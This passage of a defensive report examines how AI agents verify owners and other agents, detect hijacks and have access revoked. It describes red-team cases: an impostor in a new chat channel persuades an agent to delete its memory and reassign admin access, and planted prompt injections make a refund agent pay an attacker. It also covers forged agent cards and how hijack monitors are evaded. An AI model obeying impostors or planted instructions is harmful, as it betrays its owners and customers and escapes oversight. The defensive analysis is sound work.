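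South and colleagues accept this limitation, and would use the customer's description to guide the agent and the exact rules to limit what it can do. That division seems right, and it also shows how much a mandate can help the shop in a dispute. If the $400 coffee machine was outside the signed limits, the shop should not have accepted the order. If it was within them but the customer dislikes it, the shop's returns policy will be more useful than the signature for settling the dispute.

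## How agents check their owners and other agents

Agents also have to check who is sending them instructions, because some of the people and agents who send them lie about who they are. The shop's refund agent, for example, should obey the manager but not a customer who uses the manager's name in a chat.

### A false owner in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source program that Okta also tested. Each had an owner, an email account and files that served as its memory, and could run commands on its own cloud machine. People reached the agents mainly through Discord, a chat service.

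In the eighth case study, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives each account a permanent ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed that the name and ID did not match and refused again.

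Next, the researcher opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. There, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded. It accepted the researcher as Chris, apparently because of the display name and the tone of the messages, and began preparing to shut down its system. On the researcher's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of the people it dealt with. The researcher was also able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access.

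The account ID was the same in both channels. Ash probably caught the first attempt because it remembered the stranger, not because it knew its owner's ID. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to the agent's standing instructions so it is available in every channel.

The paper reports no number of trials for this case and says that it did not aim to estimate failure rates. Ash ran on a single model, Kimi K2.5, so we can't tell from this case how often Ash would make this mistake, or whether an agent on another model would make it at all. The case does show that passing an identity check in one conversation is poor evidence about the next. The weakness is probably common, because any agent that starts each conversation afresh and knows its owner only by name has it.

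Checking identity achieves little if the agent then does what strangers ask. Some of the researchers didn't need to impersonate anyone. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, ran file commands for a researcher who never claimed to be their owner, and Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails.

### Taking identity from the channel instead of the message

An agent should identify a message's sender through a channel that has verified the sender, never through text the sender writes. The sender controls the display name, the email sign-off and how authoritative the message sounds, but the chat service supplies the account ID.

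The shop could apply this rule to its refund agent as follows:

1. The shop stores the manager's account ID in a settings file that the agent can't edit.
2. When a message arrives, the chat service supplies the sender's account ID separately from the text.
3. Ordinary software, not the language model, compares the two IDs.
4. If they match, the software makes the manager's tools available in that conversation. Otherwise, the agent can still answer questions, but it can't raise the refund limit or delete files.

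The settings file has to be kept where the agent can't change it, because OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own instructions. An impostor who fooled such an agent even once could tell it to replace the owner's ID with the impostor's.

The software also has to control the tools itself. Shapira and colleagues explain that a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text and can't reliably separate them. If the software identified the manager's messages only by adding the words "from the manager", a customer could type those words too.

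A verified ID identifies an account, not the person using it. In another of the case studies, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents refused to cooperate, which was sensible because the email came from the researcher's own address. But they then messaged the Discord account to ask whether it still belonged to Andy, and treated the reply of "yes" as proof, even though a thief would have given the same answer.

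Doug and Mira also treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on the same account. They rejected every other kind of proof the researcher offered, such as a photograph, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained control by offering such proof. The shop can avoid both problems by agreeing on a recovery procedure in advance, such as confirmation from a second manager through a different system.

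### Agent cards

Account IDs are less useful for checking another company's agent, which may use a different chat service or none. The shop's delivery agent might, for example, book a courier through the courier company's agent. The two can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and that reached version 1.0 in March 2026.

Under A2A, each agent describes itself in an agent card. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), the card is a file that states who the agent is, what it can do, where to send it work and how to authenticate. The A2A Project recommends that public agents publish their cards at a fixed path on their own domain. Clients can also get cards from a registry or from their own settings.

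The timing of the search affects who can check the card. The IETF draft *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) distinguishes looking up an agent before a task from looking one up during it. If the shop's staff choose the courier beforehand, they can check its domain. An agent that searches during a task may have to judge an unfamiliar agent's card alone.

The card's contents come from its publisher. Ghumare cites two kinds of abuse that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. A forger can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address where work is sent, so the shop's agent sends the customer's details to the forger. The descriptions in a card can also contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them.

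A card can mislead without any hidden instructions. A2A doesn't define skills precisely, so the client's model often has to choose an agent by reading the descriptions. Trustwave SpiderLabs, another security team, found that a malicious agent could get most of the tasks by exaggerating its abilities, without faking its identity.

### What a signature on a card proves

Before signing a card, the publisher's software puts the text into a standard form so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The client rebuilds this form before it checks the signature. The signature can include the web address of the public key.

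As with signed web requests, a valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed this exact card, not that the key belongs to the courier or that the description is true. The client has to know beforehand which key or domain to expect.

The table compares three ways in which the shop's agent could treat a card that claims to come from the courier.

| Card | Ignores signatures | Accepts any valid signature | Requires the courier's known key |
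|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy with the old signature | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Altered copy signed with the forger's key | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Card with a lookalike name, signed by its publisher | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Courier's own card, with exaggerated skills | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Signing a card is optional. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the specification tells clients to verify signatures "when present". A forger can avoid this check by deleting the signature, so the shop should refuse an unsigned card in the name of any company that normally signs its cards.

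A signature may not mean that anyone reviewed the card, either. AG2, a framework for building agents, can change a card for each request and sign the changed version automatically. An intruder who can alter the card on a server that does this will get a valid signature for the altered version.

Few organisations publish usable agent cards so far. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations with a card in August, but only ten had one that a client following the standard could read. A shop that accepted only valid, signed cards could therefore deal with agents from at most ten of these organisations.

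### How tools and their clients describe themselves

Agents usually connect to tools through a different standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, the client is the program that connects an agent to a tool, such as a calendar or a payment service. The client provides its own name and version, and the tool's supplier writes the description that the agent's model reads, so both are only claims. A supplier can give a tool almost the same name as the shop's payment tool and describe it as the newer version.

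A client that needs access to a user's account can offer better evidence by identifying itself with the web address of a metadata file. The file contains the client's name and the addresses where it may receive the result of a sign-in. The authorisation server downloads the file and sends the result only to one of those addresses, so if an impostor quotes a well-known client's file, the result goes to the real client.

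This protection is weaker for programs on the user's own computer, because their return addresses point back to that computer. A malicious program there can present the well-known client's file as its own and receive the result. The user sees the familiar name on the approval page and has little reason to object.

### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

The shop might also want evidence that doesn't come from the courier, such as proof that a trade association has approved the courier's agent. Verifiable credentials can provide this. They are signed statements that an issuer makes about a holder, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check them.

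The holder needs an identifier that works outside any one company. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without applying to a central authority. It points to a document, often on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls), that lists the owner's public keys.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, combine the two for agents. In the courier example, their system would work like this:

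1. The courier company creates two pairs of keys and registers a DID for its agent. The agent gets one private key for daily use. The company keeps the other, which is the only one that can change the DID's document.
2. The agent sends the trade association a signed request for a credential.
3. The association confirms with the company that the agent belongs to it, tests the agent's claims and signs a credential that names the agent's DID.
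4. Later, the shop's agent asks for proof and sends a nonce.
5. The courier's agent signs a reply that contains the credential and the nonce.
6. The shop's agent looks up the DID, finds the public key and checks the signature and nonce. It also confirms that it trusts the issuer, that the credential names this DID and that it hasn't expired.

As with a key-bound token, a copied credential is useless without the agent's private key. Someone who steals that key can pose as the agent but can't lock the company out, because only the company can change the document.

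In Xu and colleagues' design, the issuer also checks which model the agent uses. It asks the agent to write some text and looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's developer builds into its output. An agent could pass by forwarding the request to the model it claims to use. It could also switch models after it receives the credential.

### AgentDID's check of an agent's current state

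Credentials go out of date, so AgentDID adds two checks when the agents meet. One is a readiness probe, a small task with new contents each time. In one example, the agent must summarise a text, get today's date with one tool and compute a hash of the text with another, all before a deadline. A good answer shows that the agent is online and that its model and tools work. The response time gives some idea of how busy the agent is.

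The context check tests whether both agents have the same record of their conversation. Each agent computes a hash of its record, and the hashes match only if the records are identical. This would reveal that the courier's agent had restarted and lost the delivery address. It would not have helped Ash, because the conversation in the private channel was new to both sides. The other half of the system would have helped, because the false Chris did not have the real owner's key.

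Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can control the network and any number of agents and tries to fake an identity or a state. They also assume the issuer and the company registering the agent are honest. They argue that the attacker has a negligible chance of success under these and some standard cryptographic assumptions.

The argument is convincing for identity but weaker for state. An agent could forward the probe to a more capable agent and sign the answer as its own. The proof excludes this case by defining readiness as whatever the verifier can observe from outside. A correct answer also doesn't show that the agent will be honest once it has the job.

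The experiments measured speed and cost but did not include attacks. Xu and colleagues registered 100 DIDs on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Each registration took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 at the main network's average prices for the year to November 2025.

A complete check took about 13.5 seconds. Looking up and verifying the identity took roughly 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain. The readiness probe took about as long, mainly because of the outside language model, and the context check took less than a second. The total time barely changed as the number of pairs of agents checking each other at once rose from one to 50. With 50 pairs, the system completed 3.25 checks a second.

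A thirteen-second wait is acceptable before a delivery contract but too long before every message. Xu and colleagues wanted to manage the identities of millions of agents, but a test with 50 pairs doesn't establish that their system can work at that scale.

### A four-layer identity

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, object that a valid DID reveals nothing about a model that somebody has secretly replaced. Their ABCD framework therefore gives an agent four layers of identity:

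- The algorithmic layer records a hash of the model and its version.
- The behavioural layer records how the agent performs over time, such as its response times and how often it refuses requests.
- The cryptographic layer is the DID and its keys.
- The delegation layer names the agent's owner and sets time limits on what the agent may do.

The behavioural layer is meant to detect when an agent's model has been replaced. In Ramil and colleagues' example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system tolerates a difference of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alert but one of 230 does not.

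Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can therefore avoid detection by choosing a replacement model that behaves similarly enough to the original. A slow network could also trigger a false alarm. The recorded hash can't show whether the model was replaced, because the owner keeps the weights private and nobody else can compare the running model with the hash. Hardware evidence could help, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that the framework works on more machines.

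The paper offers a formal model and a worked example but no experiment. Its framework can show who owns a harmful agent, but it can't make a pseudonymous owner pay for the damage beyond any deposit made in advance.

### Who issues a name and who can withdraw it

Ramil and colleagues prefer DIDs to names from a central registrar because operators can copy and retire agents within moments, across platforms that don't share a registrar. The alternatives are domain names, which A2A cards and signed web requests use, and company directories such as Microsoft Entra.

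| | Domain names | Company directory | Decentralised registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may issue a name? | A registrar sells domains, and each owner names agents within its own | The company's administrators and anyone they authorise | Anyone with a key and the registration fee |
| Who can withdraw it? | The registrar, or the owner for names within the domain | The administrators | Whoever holds the administrative key; issuers can withdraw only their own credentials |
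| What must a newcomer prove? | Control of the domain | That someone in the company approves | Possession of the key, plus a credential if the other party requires one |
| How might an impostor get in? | With a similar-looking domain | By deceiving an administrator | With a new DID and a familiar display name |

The registration fee is a weak barrier. Ramil and colleagues expect it to make mass registration "prohibitively expensive", but at the price Xu and colleagues estimate, registering a thousand false agents would cost about $880. A fraudster could recover that with three stolen $400 coffee machines. A company directory is much harder to fill with false agents because a person has to approve each new entry, but this makes it unsuitable for strangers.

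Withdrawing a permission through a blockchain takes time as well. In Ramil and colleagues' example, large trades wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, so that the owner can cancel them. A cancellation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has to send it within roughly the first nine minutes to be sure of stopping the trade. An administrator can disable a directory account faster, though tokens already issued may keep working until they expire.

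Decentralised registries still require a trusted party. Anyone can create a name in them, so the shop has to decide which issuers' credentials to accept, much as it decides which domains to recognise. An impostor can also register its own valid DID and call itself the courier. The shop can detect this through a lookup only if it already knows the courier's real DID, just as Ash would have needed to know its owner's account ID.

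For its own agents, the shop should use its company directory. For a courier it already deals with, a signed card on the courier's known domain is probably enough. DIDs are more useful when an agent works across many platforms and needs to carry its credentials between them. The shop can also combine the two systems by accepting a DID that the courier publishes on its website. An intruder who took over that website could publish a different DID, so the shop should confirm any change with the courier through a separate channel.

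## When a genuine agent is hijacked, copied or has to be cut off

An agent can pass every check described so far and still work for an attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The hijacked agent follows these instructions with its token, key and approved software unchanged.

Valenzuela gives the example of an agent that summarises a supplier's contract. The contract contains hidden instructions to collect any credentials the agent can see, send them to an outside address and not mention it. The user gets a good summary, the security team gets no alert, and the logs look "spotless". Whether the logs look clean depends on what the company records. Sign-in logs would look normal, but a log of everything the agent sent would at least contain the outside address.

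### A hijacked refund agent in the logs

Suppose the shop's refund agent signs in at 10:00 and receives a token valid for one hour. The agent is allowed to refund up to $50 per order, to the customer's card or, if that card has expired, to a gift card. The first complaint it opens contains instructions that an attacker planted. The agent starts refunding other customers' orders to the attacker's gift card, making two $40 refunds a minute.

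| Log entry | On its own | Next to the other entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00: signs in with its own key | Normal | Normal |
| 10:00: opens a complaint about a broken kettle | Normal | The unusual activity starts here |
| 10:00 to 10:12: looks up 24 orders | Normal, because it looks up orders all day | None of them belongs to the customer who complained |
| 10:00 to 10:12: makes 24 refunds of $40 | Each is under the limit | None of these customers had complained |
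| 10:00 to 10:12: sends the refunds to a gift card | Allowed if a card has expired | All 24 go to the same gift card |

The warning sign is one complaint followed by refunds on several unrelated customers' orders, all to one destination. No single entry justifies an alarm, but a rule triggered by three such refunds would have raised one within two minutes. In this example, the shop's monitoring doesn't raise the alarm until 10:12.

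### Is a valid credential necessary but not sufficient?

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a valid credential is necessary but not sufficient for "authentic agency", meaning that the agent is really acting for its registered principal. They reason that checks on an agent's key, software and authority give the same result before and after a hijack, so the checks can't show whom the agent is serving.

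The refund agent shows that a valid credential is not enough reason to trust an agent. The same is true of human employees, but agents are easier to corrupt because an attacker only has to send them the kind of message they read all day, and one message may work on every copy of an agent.

An agent can be faithful to its customer without a valid credential, although the shop needs one to have good reason to trust the agent. An assistant whose token expired a minute ago may still be doing exactly what its customer wants, and an agent in the customer's own browser may never have had a credential of its own.

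Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard for telling services immediately that a token is no longer valid, but there is no reliable hijack detector to trigger it. They therefore overstate the problem when they also write that identity systems have no mechanism to detect a hijack or withdraw trust in response. They suggest building a detector into the credential check, so that a hijacked agent would lose its access automatically.

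Finally, they ask whether anyone could ever prove an agent's intent cryptographically. The shop can refuse 24 refunds to one gift card without such a proof, but it would need something like one to catch a hijacked agent that approves a single undeserved refund, because that refund looks just like an honest mistake.

### One agent counted as hundreds

Running many copies of an agent is normal, and the shop rarely cares how many there are. The number matters when a service counts agents, for example in a vote or a reputation score. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to inflate the count. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a person has to recruit accomplices to do this, while an agent's operator only needs more computing power.

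Suppose the shop's delivery agent chooses couriers by the ratings that other companies' agents have given them. Forty agents have given one courier an average of 2.5 out of 5. The courier then runs 300 copies of a single agent, and each copy rates the courier 5, which raises its average to 4.7.

Requiring every rater to run in an enclave would not prevent this. Each of the 300 enclaves can produce a genuine report with its own key. The reports prove that 300 copies of the approved software are running, but one party may own them all. The requirement makes the attack only slightly more expensive. Jin and colleagues' enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, so 300 machines would cost about $58 for an hour.

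Rate limits have a similar weakness. A limit of one rating per credential stops copies that share a credential, so the courier would get a separate credential for each copy. A limit on ratings per hour only slows the attack.

The rating service gets a better result if it counts each operator once rather than each agent. The 300 copies then add a single 5, and the average rises only to 2.56. The courier could still register several companies, so the service could accept ratings only from agents whose principals have paid for a delivery. The courier could buy deliveries from itself, but each purchase would leave a payment record.

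### Limits, approvals and logs

Since the shop can't rule out a hijack, it should limit how much damage one can do. Valenzuela recommends putting a check between the agent and its tools that compares every action with a written list of what the job requires. For the refund agent, ordinary software could apply three rules:

- The customer who placed the order must have an open complaint about it.
- The money must go back to the card that paid, unless a member of staff approves another destination.
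- Refunds may not exceed $400 an hour in total.

The first rule alone would have stopped every refund in the example. The attacker could still complain about their own order and get one undeserved refund, but shops faced that kind of fraud before they had agents.

The shop should require fresh approval for steps it can't undo, such as a refund to a gift card, which a thief can spend within minutes. But staff, like customers, can tire of approval prompts, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that they may then grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. If the shop asks too rarely, an agent may keep using authority that made sense only at the start of a task.

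The shop also has to test whether the agent waits for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a manager who rejected the request might be too late. With live AI models, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This seems less common in everyday work, since models doing ordinary customer-service tasks made their changes one at a time.

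Khan's remedy is a separate program that holds every action until someone has decided whether to allow it. It blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if the agent cannot act without going through it.

To investigate an incident, the shop needs a log that links each action to one running copy of the agent and to the person or task it was serving. For a refund, the entry should include the copy's identifier, the complaint, the customer, the token and any approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds the time of the last permission check and the number of actions so far. In Microsoft Entra, the `agentType` field distinguishes agents' activity from ordinary applications', according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*.

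### How well monitoring detects hijacks

Fixed rules catch only the attacks that somebody expected, so researchers have built detectors that examine how an agent uses its tools. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes one that compares each action with the agent's earlier runs before allowing it, and refers unclear cases to a language model. It blocked 96.8% of attacks and preserved 96.4% of legitimate use. It did less well with shopping and GitHub agents, whose legitimate work often depends on details from outside text. The refund agent would probably be difficult too, because it gets order numbers from customers' messages.

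Tests like this contain a far higher share of attacks than a shop is likely to see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations, including Agent-Sentry's. In those that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal samples, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. They then ran several detectors on two public collections of agent sessions, AgentDrift (synthetic) and AgentDojo (recorded runs). The table applies the resulting error rates to 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are hijacks.

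| Detector | Test data | Hijacks caught, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts which tools the agent used, plus general features such as session length | AgentDrift | 15 | 188 |
| Reads the order of tool use, plus the same features | AgentDrift | 14 | 44 |
| AlignmentCheck, using Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 18 | 170 |
| AlignmentCheck, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 18 | 37 |
| AlignmentCheck, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 17 | 307 |

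AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, has a language model judge whether each action pursues a goal the user didn't set.

The first two rows support basing alarms on the order of tool use. The detector that read this order caught almost as many hijacks as the one that counted tools, with about a quarter of the false alarms. But it depended on recognizing the tools, and when Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool's name, it wrongly flagged 74% of the sessions without a hijack. It also relied on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can influence. Longer planted text cut its detection rate from 68% to zero.

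None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The shop should therefore test any detector on its own agents' sessions, and again whenever it gives them a new tool. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a similar failure in a monitor that looked for unusual responses. The monitor did well at first, but wrongly flagged 92% of normal responses once the inputs became more varied. Comparing each response only with earlier responses to the same prompt reduced that rate to 30%.

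An operator that runs its own model can also check the model's internal activity for signs of a hijack. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that does this. On one small model, Qwen3-8B, the probe caught 97% of hijacks and wrongly flagged 5% of other cases. At those rates, the shop's 1,000 sessions would produce about 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

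With so many false alarms, disabling the agent at each one would interrupt a lot of honest work. The shop could instead pause refunds to new destinations after an alarm until a member of staff has looked at the session. It shouldn't leave that decision to the model. *LogJack* (2026) planted instructions in logs read by agents that repair cloud systems, and found that models good at noticing such instructions could still run dangerous commands.

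Valenzuela also recommends honey tokens, which are decoy credentials or records that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. An alarm from one is rarely false, which is especially valuable when hijacks are rare. However, the hijacked refund agent uses only the refund and order systems, so it might not touch one.

### Shutting down an agent with a one-hour token

A staff member receives the 10:12 alarm and disables the agent's account at 10:15. In Entra, this stops the agent from signing in and getting new tokens, but the agent still has the token it received at 10:00. If the payment system checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will accept that token until 11:00.

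| Time | Event | Refunds so far | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Hijack | 0 | $0 |
| 10:12 | Alarm | 24 | $960 |
| 10:15 | Account disabled | 30 | $1,200 |
| 11:00 | Token expires | 120 | $4,800 |

Three quarters of the loss comes after the shop has disabled the account. The delay can be longer in practice. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security consultancy ERNW, puts it at up to 90 minutes for user accounts, because some Entra tokens last that long.

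Parakhin (2026) states in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that if an agent makes *v* requests per minute and its token lasts *T* minutes, it can make up to *v* × *T* requests after someone withdraws its access. A one-hour token may be acceptable for a person who clicks a few times a minute, but an agent can make many more requests in that time.

The shop could shorten the delay in several ways. The figures in the table are for an agent that keeps making two refunds a minute with no hourly limit.

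| Arrangement | When the refunds stop | Refunds after 10:15 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no further check | 11:00 | 90 | $4,800 |
| Revocation signal that takes 15 minutes | 10:30 | 30 | $2,400 |
| Five-minute tokens | 10:20 at the latest | Up to 10 | Up to $1,600 |
| Tokens that each allow ten refunds | 10:20 at the latest | Up to 10 | Up to $1,600 |
| Revocation signal that takes 40 seconds | 10:15:40 | 1 or 2 | Up to $1,280 |
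| Account check before every refund | 10:15 | 0 | $1,200 |

None of these would recover the first $1,200. To reduce that loss, the shop needs a faster alarm or the $400 hourly limit, which would have stopped the refunds by about 10:05.

### What faster revocation costs

With five-minute tokens, each agent contacts the authorisation server twelve times an hour instead of once. If the server is down for more than five minutes, every agent stops. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and called them a "blunt object" that made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. Short lifetimes also don't stop a hijack that nobody has noticed, because the agent keeps renewing its token. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that some agent communication protocols don't require short lifetimes, so a token may last for hours.

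A limit on the number of uses works better for fast agents. If the refund agent worked ten times as fast, five-minute tokens would allow up to 100 refunds after 10:15, but a ten-use token would allow no more than ten. Parakhin compared the methods in a simulation of an agent that makes 100 requests per time step. After revocation, the agent made 6,000 unauthorised requests with an ordinary expiring token, 500 with a revocation signal and 50 with a 50-use credential. These figures follow from the settings Parakhin chose, so they illustrate the rule but don't measure a real system. A busy agent does have to renew a use-limited credential often.

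Checking the account before every refund is the fastest way to stop the agent, but it adds a network request each time. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers this delay acceptable in most cases. The delay grows when agents delegate to one another, because the service may have to check every grant in the chain. According to ERNW, Microsoft decided against offering such a check in Entra because running it on every request would take too many resources. The shop could limit the delay by checking the account only for refunds, not when the agent reads orders.

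Revocation signals avoid the extra request because the identity system notifies services directly when someone disables an account, and the services then reject that account's tokens. Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, usually acts within minutes but can take up to 15. ERNW tested it with user accounts and found that SharePoint and Teams mostly reacted in 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. These times are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

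ERNW found support for these signals in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could check, and other companies have no public way to add support to their own. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the signals work for programs' accounts only on requests to Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft's cloud data, and only if the program asks for them. The refund agent's token for the shop's own payment system would therefore get no protection.

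Where the signals work, Microsoft may issue tokens that last up to 28 hours, reasoning that it no longer needs expiry to end access. ERNW objects that a stolen token would then work for 28 hours if nothing triggered a signal, though only seven of the 33 services issued such long tokens. The longer lifetime also means that a token can keep working for longer if a signal fails. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes an undated test in which a token still worked for almost a day after the application's account was deleted.

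### What to do at 10:15

The shop should do more than disable the account. The fastest way to stop the refunds is probably to block the agent at the payment system, which the shop controls. If the agent also uses Microsoft Graph, an administrator can mark its account as compromised. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that this ends an application's access early if its tokens support revocation signals.

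The shop also has to stop the running program. Khan found that in some frameworks, an action already under way could still finish after the operator cancelled the run. If the planted message may have reached other agents, an administrator can block new tokens for every agent in the company at once, but this interrupts all their work.

If the refund agent delegated tasks to other agents, their tokens may keep working after it is cut off. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such chains of delegation "largely unsolved". The shop should use the log to find those agents and cut them off separately.

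Before turning the refund agent back on, staff need to take the kettle complaint out of its queue and check its memory for instructions the attacker left. Otherwise the agent may read the same text and start again. The shop can prepare for an incident like this by disabling a harmless test agent and timing how long each of the shop's services keeps accepting its token.
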